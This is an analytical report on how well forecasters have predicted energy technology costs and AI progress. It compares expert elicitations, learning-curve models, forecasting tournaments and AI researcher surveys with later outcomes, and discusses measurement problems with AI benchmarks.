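The usual alternative to asking experts is to extrapolate past costs, with one of two simple rules. Wright's law dates from 1936 and is named after Theodore Wright. It holds that cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything ever made:

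cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by a fixed share, 1 − 2^(−b), which energy researchers call the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 0.8³, or 51% of its starting level. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a fixed share each year, regardless of production.

The two rules give the same forecast unless production growth speeds up or slows down. If production doubles every four years, for example, a learning rate of 20% means costs fall 5.4% a year. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

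Neither rule gives percentiles until someone adds a description of the errors. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress*, did this for Moore's law. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. Their full version lets shocks in neighbouring years be correlated. With independent shocks, the logarithm of cost h years ahead has this forecast variance:

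variance = σ² × (h + h²/m)

σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Dividing by h² turns it into the variance of the average yearly rate, σ² × (1/h + 1/m), which has the same form as the formula for long-run growth in the comparison with Christensen and colleagues' survey.

If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10 and there are 20 past changes, the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost after ten years is 0.10 × √(10 + 5), or 0.39. Around a median of 65, the 80% range then runs from about 40 to 107, which allows for a rise in cost. The range of 50 to 90 that the expert gave in the earlier example would be reasonable only if the expert knew something about the next decade that can't be inferred from the past trend.

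Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data for 53 technologies and found that forecast errors for different technologies and horizons followed one common distribution. Forecasters can therefore give a sensible range for the future cost of a technology even if its record is fairly short. Way et al. (2022) used probabilistic cost forecasts that they had validated on past data to estimate that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars.

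Both the rules and the experts forecast onshore wind costs poorly. The experts' median forecasts were consistent with the long-term learning rate of 10% to 20%, but the rate from 2014 to 2019 was 35% to 46%.

Unexpectedly high levels of government-subsidised construction, a common defence of pessimistic forecasts, can't be the main reason that onshore wind costs fell faster than forecast. The published figures imply that cumulative capacity grew by only about three-quarters of a doubling in those five years. A forecaster who had known this in advance and applied the long-term learning rate would have predicted a cost fall of 8% to 15%, but the actual fall was 28% to 36%.

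Offshore wind costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so an extrapolation would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly predicted that costs would fall, but costs fell much faster than they expected.

The experts' 2020 revision also looks more reasonable under the random walk. If shocks are permanent, forecasters should respond to a surprise by lowering the whole forecast to the new cost and changing the trend only slightly, since five years add little to a long record. The experts revised their medians this way. But they kept their ranges the same width, which is harder to defend, because a run of large shocks is also evidence that σ is larger than it seemed.

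### Experts and models on the same technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the most systematic comparison. They found six energy technologies with both expert percentiles and observed costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016 and looked at most ten years ahead. The model-based forecasts came from four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law, and started from various past years.

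The models did better than the experts overall. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. But both the models' and the experts' medians were too high for five of the six, and some of the experts' ranges did contain the 2019 cost.

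Six technologies is a small sample. If the two approaches were equally good, one chosen in advance would still come closer on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. That figure assumes the six comparisons were independent, which they weren't. Meng and colleagues attribute the general underestimate of progress to structural change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. One such change can make all the forecasts inaccurate at once.

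The effective number of outcomes is the number of independent results that would give as much information as a set of correlated ones. If every pair among n forecast errors has the same correlation ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, six technologies are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred to just under two, so adding more technologies from the same sector and decade wouldn't help much.

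The models may also have had better coverage largely because their ranges were wider. Meng and colleagues also made forecasts for ten technologies in 2030, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. A fair comparison would therefore also need something like the pinball score. The models' closer medians are separate evidence in their favor, since the width of a range doesn't affect its median. Meng and colleagues say their result shouldn't be taken as proof that models are better in all or even most cases.

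Other evidence supports the finding that experts' ranges were too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, say that experts' past technology forecasts have generally proved inaccurate and often seriously overconfident. Granger Morgan, who praised the growth survey by Christensen and colleagues, co-wrote the paper.

Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher interviewed by Quartz, suggests that one reason for the pessimism is that experts risk being laughed at if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has done so. That is a decline of about 15% a year, which sounds less absurd, so experts might predict larger falls if surveys asked for the yearly rate. Nobody seems to have tried this with energy costs, but Haan and colleagues found a large effect of the same kind when they asked the public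 about stock returns.

### Nuclear power and other costs that rose

In nuclear power, the expensive errors have been cost estimates that were too low. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were expected to cost about $14 billion and ended up costing more than $30 billion. France's Flamanville 3 reactor was estimated at about €3 billion, cost more than €13 billion, and started up 12 years late. These estimates were budgets for single projects, not percentile forecasts for a typical plant, so they don't measure calibration. But they show that a large energy technology can become much more expensive even as engineers gain experience with it.

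One likely reason for the difference is that factories turn out solar panels by the million, whereas construction crews build reactors on site, a few at a time. The 2030 forecasts by Meng and colleagues fit this explanation. The model-based forecasts were lower than the experts' for modular technologies, which consist of many small identical units, and higher for less modular ones. If the model-based forecasts are right, experts are too pessimistic about the cost of panels and too optimistic about the cost of large plants. Widening the experts' ranges on both sides is therefore safer than lowering all their forecasts in response to the solar and wind record, which would make the nuclear forecasts worse.

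Wind and solar costs have also risen at times. Solar prices edged up in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive. Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, described cancelled offshore wind projects and failed procurement rounds in Britain and the United States, along with moderate cost increases for solar and onshore wind. It advised planners to consider futures in which costs fall only a little or rise.

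This complicates scoring the 2020 wind survey, whose first target year was 2025. The team again told experts to assume no change in materials prices or the wider economy, but this time interest rates and steel prices rose sharply. The instruction made experts look slightly too pessimistic in 2015 and may now make them look too optimistic, so anyone comparing the 2025 percentiles with actual costs will have to decide how much of any miss to blame on the experts.

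### Which technologies get tested

A comparison like the one by Meng and colleagues can include only technologies that were built in large enough quantities to have an observed cost in 2019. It leaves out technologies that never left the laboratory, for which optimistic experts were most wrong. The databases used for Wright's law and Moore's law have a similar bias, because long cost records exist mainly for products that people kept buying. The finding that experts are too pessimistic about costs therefore partly reflects the selection of successful technologies.

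Experts in the 2015 survey gave percentiles for floating wind turbines, but by 2019 there were too few commercial projects to check them against. Angliviel de La Beaumelle et al. (2025) have since asked experts about floating wind off California, where the sea is too deep for fixed foundations. The experts' cost estimates differed by a factor of at least three, and their probabilities of failure for most parts of the system ranged from 0.01% to 20%.

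When experts disagree this much, the resulting variance depends largely on how their forecasts are combined. If two experts' medians differ by a factor of three and each forecast has the standard deviation of 0.22 from the earlier example, pooling the forecasts gives a standard deviation of 0.59 for log cost, while averaging their percentiles leaves it at 0.22.

The wind experts were supposed to allow for changes in markets and policies, but their cost percentiles don't show how much construction they assumed. Wiser and colleagues had to take capacity projections from elsewhere to calculate the learning rates implied by the answers. Readers also can't tell from the results whether an expert misjudged the technology or the subsidies. Future surveys could separate these errors by asking for percentiles of capacity, and then for percentiles of cost at two or three given levels of capacity.

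### Checks published in 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence mostly agrees with the old. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies which found that many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) gives an example from electric trucks. Link and others compiled a database of 1,100 expert forecasts, and a single curve fitted to these widely scattered forecasts puts battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Market prices reached that level in 2024. This comparison tests the centre of the forecasts, not any individual expert's range.

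The same paper recommends Wright's law instead. Battery costs have fallen by 28% with each doubling of production, and production has grown by 60% a year. From these trends, the paper projects a price of $27 in 2050. But a fall from $100 to $27 requires only four doublings, or about six years of growth at 60% a year. If production really grew at that pace until 2050, Wright's law would give a price of about 30 cents. The $27 forecast must therefore be based on much slower growth, and it depends on that assumption at least as much as on the learning curve's very close fit to past data.

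*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a way to project costs from experts' ratings of a technology, without asking them to forecast costs. In a 2024 study, Sievert and others had experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much custom work each project needs. They then matched the ratings to the learning rates of past technologies with similar features. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to make heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

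The method is promising because experts can judge how complex a turbine is from what they know today. But the test covers only three technologies, whose costs had already fallen when the researchers designed the method, and a wide range overlaps with actual costs more easily than a narrow one. A stronger test will be forecasting the costs of a technology such as advanced geothermal power, where they aren't yet known.

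Learning curves also leave out some of the uncertainty about the analyst's assumptions, so the percentiles from any single curve are probably too close together for a young technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. An analyst has to decide, for instance, whether experience with one design or in one region lowers costs for the others. Different defensible choices gave materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

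## Forecasts of AI test scores that can now be checked

Energy experts' percentiles could be tested only years after the surveys. People who forecast AI progress often wait just one year for results, because they can forecast scores on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. But few of these forecasts have outcomes yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

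### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts. They gave full probability distributions rather than a few percentiles. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each benchmark and year.

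MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two benchmarks, one tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can recognise what is in images that someone has altered to fool it. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

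| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Progress was faster than the central forecast on three benchmarks and slower on the fourth. Two of the four results fell outside their 90% intervals. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have at least two such misses about 5% of the time. But both misses were on tests of language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, so one unusually good year for those models could explain both.

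The MATH result also depended heavily on the deadline. The best published score was about 7% until the day the question resolved, when the Minerva model's developers reported 50.3%. If they had reported it a day later, the central forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters would still have badly underestimated the pace of progress, since they didn't expect a score above 50% until June 2025.

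Hypermind's software caused some of the narrowness by limiting how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without this limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

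The forecasters had very little past data, since few people had tried to get a good MATH score by 2021. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. The best score on LAMBADA, for example, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had checked a few such cases would probably have kept the low central forecast but raised the upper percentiles a lot.

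Some forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, while Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

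Two results are too few to show that the width of a distribution was right, and Steinhardt notes the small sample himself.

The best models have passed 90% on both benchmarks, so the scores no longer separate the leading systems. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people selected for very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. They also gave probability distributions for the best AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2024 and 2030.

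The median AI expert's forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's forecast from about the same time had almost the same median (80.7%) but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. At the 95th percentile, the best system would therefore get 2.5% of questions wrong in his forecast, half the experts' 5%. The superforecasters' first answers were much lower, with a 95th percentile of only 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, and raised their forecasts in the final stage.

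The tournament's organisers later published an accuracy report on the 38 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises it and gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts. For the last row, participants forecast the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025.

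| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure in the table is the probability of progress at least as fast as what occurred, both groups' medians underestimated progress on all four questions, because every figure is below 50%. An 80% interval leaves out 10% at each end, so the experts' intervals would have contained the three test scores and narrowly missed the Olympiad date. The superforecasters' intervals would have contained only the QuALITY score.

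The experts' medians were wrong in the same direction every time, but their intervals included most of the outcomes. For a calibrated forecaster, these probabilities would average about 50% in the long run. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 4% chance of an average as low as the experts' and about a 0.1% chance of one as low as the superforecasters'. If all four outcomes reflect a single surprise about language models, those chances rise to about 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere between, so the experts' record is compatible with decent calibration, while the superforecasters' is harder to defend.

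Across the resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, by contrast, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. Taking the median across participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even these combined forecasts did not clearly beat the trend rule.

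Participants also overestimated progress in some technologies. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The organisers chose the questions in advance, so the tournament, unlike the comparisons of past energy forecasts, included technologies that nobody ended up building at scale.

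### The 2025 survey and its individual intervals

The contest and the tournament mostly provide evidence about groups. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, also collected intervals from individuals. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025 and could add 80% intervals (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025).

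Most respondents were not senior specialists. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. They also tended to expect fast progress, and half predicted that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* gives the results. The second column shows the best score when the survey opened.

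| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Individual 80% intervals that contained the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
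| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. This is the best coverage for individual forecasters in the evidence so far, although the technology they were forecasting has a short history. The finance chiefs' 80% ranges for stock returns contained the result only 36% of the time.

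But these 684 intervals concern only five outcomes. Two landed almost exactly on the group's median, so even intervals that were much too narrow could have contained them. Fewer than 40% of the people who forecast a benchmark gave a valid interval, and those who did may have had more practice. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI changed the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

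In the FrontierMath row, the group's median forecast was only 0.7 points from the result, yet nearly a quarter of its members' 80% intervals missed it. If forecasts are roughly normal, this happens when people's central forecasts vary slightly more than each person's stated uncertainty would suggest.

Some of that disagreement came from timing. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made after it was about 10 points too high. The overall median was nearly perfect because the two groups' errors offset each other.

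People can also expect too much after a surprise. In May 2025, the person who wrote Epoch AI's analysis predicted that the best FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, the median respondent expected scores to approach 90%, partly because companies were working hard to raise them, but the result was seven points below the forecast.

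The largest underestimate was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Some respondents thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on such a test. AI Digest had also told respondents that the best score was 35%, without knowing that a US government institute had measured 45% for another model. That error explains at most half of the 20 points, but it shows how a survey team's mistake can look like poor judgement by the respondents.

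The same survey asked about the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, projected from their latest monthly figures. The result was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion, but 58% of respondents' 80% intervals still contained it. The starting figure for this question was also out of date. Epoch AI estimates that with a correct one, respondents who expected growth at the upper end of the usual range would have forecast about $19 billion.

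It isn't clear why these forecasters did so much better than Hypermind's in 2021. Both groups were forecasting less than a year ahead, so a shorter horizon doesn't explain it. The later group had seen several years of rapid progress and was unusually likely to expect more of it. But within that group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later.

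### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in 2025 to build a record for people with stronger credentials. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results, from a panel of 339 experts. The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who qualified either in a US government-sponsored tournament or through Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting contests. A sample of the public also answers.

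Panelists get new questions in each wave of the survey. For a quantity, they give percentiles for several future dates. One question asks how much leading AI companies will be worth per employee at the end of 2026. The figure was $14.2 million in late 2025, and the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were $13 million and $21 million. For an event, panelists can give the years by which they think it has a 5% or 50% chance of happening.

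The institute reports the median answer at each percentile, which it calls the "median expert". This leaves out disagreement between respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each account for about half of the total variation in forecasts. If that split holds for a particular question, a forecast that pools the experts' distributions has twice the variance of a typical expert's forecast and is about 1.4 times as wide. If the pooled forecast were correct, and both forecasts were normal distributions with the same centre, the typical expert's 80% interval would contain only about 64% of outcomes.

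Most LEAP questions resolve from published scores or statistics, but some resolve from the panel's own votes. In one, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and forecast what share of the panel will choose each as the best match for 2030. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) objects that a forecast share of votes isn't a probability. An expert could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it did. The question's wording supports this objection, so even a correct forecast of the vote couldn't show that the reported probability was well calibrated.

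### What the panel's early results show

The clearest LEAP result so far comes from LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming-contest problems. In a survey wave from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress, and says the final figure for 2026 can't be lower than 33%.

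The median was therefore less than half the eventual answer, but the gap is less dramatic than it seems. The maintainers of LiveCodeBench Pro keep changing its problems, and a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

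The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two of the 15 problems, three fewer than the best model solved. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck is more likely to have played a part than that figure suggests, because the forecast was for the best score by any model, and the best of many scores tends to be partly lucky. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but one result on 15 problems is too little evidence to tell by how much.

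It also can't show whether their intervals were too narrow. An expert with a median of 14% and a 90th percentile of 40% made a poor central forecast, but their interval contains 33%. A quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030, so some panelists expected much more than the median expert.

METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast this length for the best system at 80% reliability. The median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers this wave of forecasts.

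This forecast hasn't resolved yet and could still be right if progress stalls, but it left room for growth of only about 10%. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, puts the doubling time for METR's 80% measure at 4.2 months. At that pace, the best system would pass 3.4 hours within about three weeks and reach roughly 11 hours by the end of the year. The median expert must have either believed that a fast and fairly steady trend was about to stop almost completely or based the forecast on older figures.

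Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who follows AI very closely and came third in the 2025 survey, made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her forecast of METR's 50% measure already seemed clearly too low. This was a large error on a single trend, but one miss is no evidence that her intervals are generally too narrow.

Another LEAP question, from February 2026, was when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of predictions about real events. In July, the institute reported that AI systems had matched them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes part of this claim. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, and Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August could be shown to beat that price after allowing for the number of tests.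 A system that copied the price would therefore do very well on those questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had already objected to how the institute summarised the superforecasters' answers to the LEAP question. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't affect whether copying the price should count as forecasting.

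### When the test itself changes

A forecaster can judge the pace of AI progress correctly and still score badly because the way of measuring it changed. Two reasonable measurements of the same model sometimes differ by as much as the forecast error that people want to explain.

On FrontierMath, OpenAI's own tests gave o3 about 25%, but Epoch AI's highest figure for the same model was 18.7%. Respondents to the 2025 survey saw OpenAI's figure as the starting point, but AI Digest resolved the question with Epoch AI's measurements. If the same gap applied at the end of the year, OpenAI's settings would have produced a final score several points higher, and the median forecast of 40% would have looked too low instead of almost exactly right.

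Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. AI Digest rejected o3's first reported score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it understood this to be the best of five attempts, while the question allowed only one. A model with an independent 22% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve 71% of them within five. Real models gain much less from extra attempts because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, but a question still has to specify the number allowed.

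There was a similar dispute over whether models could use tools on MATH. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run code. A commenter on Steinhardt's post who had helped collect human scores for the benchmark said that calculators weren't allowed, because a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possible answer. Another commenter could find no such rule in the Metaculus question. The 84.3% score had already passed the tournament experts' median for 2024, but the best score without code was still about 70%.

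Flawed test problems can limit how high scores go. When SWE-bench Verified scores stopped at 81%, an Epoch AI author doubted that flawed problems were the reason, because earlier analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% had errors. OpenAI then audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

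If no model could pass any of those problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. The true ceiling is higher, because different models had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass a faulty test. Still, the best-known case of slower progress than forecast may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the pace of AI progress. The median forecast was too high, but the seven-point error doesn't show that forecasters overestimated the models' programming ability by that much.

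A benchmark can also be corrected after a forecasting question about it has resolved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Retesting the 2025 models on the corrected problems would show how much the errors affected their scores. But it wouldn't be fair to rescore the forecasts using the new results, because the respondents were predicting results on the old version.

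OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, while the forecasts were still open, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages that can change at any time. The starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% therefore come from noticeably different tests. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. Nobody tested two other leading models, which might have scored higher.

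METR has also revised its estimates. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The May measurement differs from LEAP's forecast of 3.4 hours by only 9%, so a similar correction could change whether the result is above or below the median. METR also says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasts of the 50% measure will be hard to score if systems keep improving.

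Survey teams can avoid some of these problems by naming the benchmark version, the permitted tools, the number of attempts and the organisation whose measurement counts. Forecasters will still be uncertain about which models that organisation will test and whether it will later find mistakes, and they should include this uncertainty in their percentiles when the question asks for a published score. Two FrontierMath measurements of o3 differed by about six points, so even someone who knew exactly how capable the next models would be would have struggled to justify an 80% interval only a few points wide.

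## Surveys asking AI researchers when milestones will be reached

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led a series of surveys in which AI researchers read a description of an achievement and say when they think it will become feasible. The achievements range from folding laundry to doing every human job. In most benchmark forecasts, by contrast, people know the date and predict the score. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences answered in 2016. AI Impacts repeated it in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues.

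The most quoted question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which will exist when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not what companies have adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

### From three answers to a curve

The team asks half of the respondents how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each form gives three points on a curve that shows how the probability of HLMI grows over time.

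The team then fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are often used for waiting times, and the chance of arrival around year t is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). The number k sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches it over more or fewer years. A computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible over the three points:

error = Σ (stated probability − fitted probability)²

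Finally, the team averages everyone's fitted probabilities for each year.

Suppose one respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the three probabilities. These were the median answers in 2023, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey. The gamma curve that best fits these answers has a k of about 1.6 and a θ of about 15.5 years. A second respondent, asked for probabilities, gives 10%, 30% and 50%, the median answers to that form of the question. The table shows both sets of answers, the fitted curves and their average.

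| Years after the survey | First respondent: stated | Fitted | Second respondent: stated | Fitted | Average of the fitted curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | | 24% | 10% | 13% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 27% | 39% |
| 40 | | 82% | 50% | 51% | 66% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | | 60% | 75% |

The first curve reaches 50% after 20 years, the second after 39, and their average after about 27.

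Averaging the curves in this way is probability pooling, so the result includes the disagreement between respondents. In 2023 the pooled curve for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The first respondent's own 20% and 80% dates would be about 2032 and 2061. The survey's long upper tail therefore comes largely from disagreement between respondents and doesn't represent a typical researcher's uncertainty.

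A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When he used curves that match every answer exactly, the pooled result hardly changed. The poor fits are therefore a serious problem for scoring individuals or calculating their implied variance, but not for the headline dates.

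The method of combining people's forecasts matters more. Taking the median probability for each year, instead of the mean, always gave a narrower distribution. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. For one 2023 question, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of reaching the milestone was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

### How the wording changes the date

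Respondents as a group gave different forecasts depending on whether they were asked for years or for probabilities, although someone with a settled probability distribution would describe the same curve either way. In 2023, those asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put a 50% chance 17 years away. Those asked how probable HLMI was within a given number of years put it 34 years away. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two forms, so the gap can't be explained by different kinds of people choosing different forms.

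The same thing happens with a single occupation. Among respondents asked how likely it was that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

The gap is larger when the team asks about occupations instead of tasks. "Full automation of labour" means that, for every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues point out that HLMI seems to imply full automation, or something close to it, since an occupation is made up of tasks. But in the 2023 survey, the forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The table gives the median answers behind those dates, from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

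| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Probability within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

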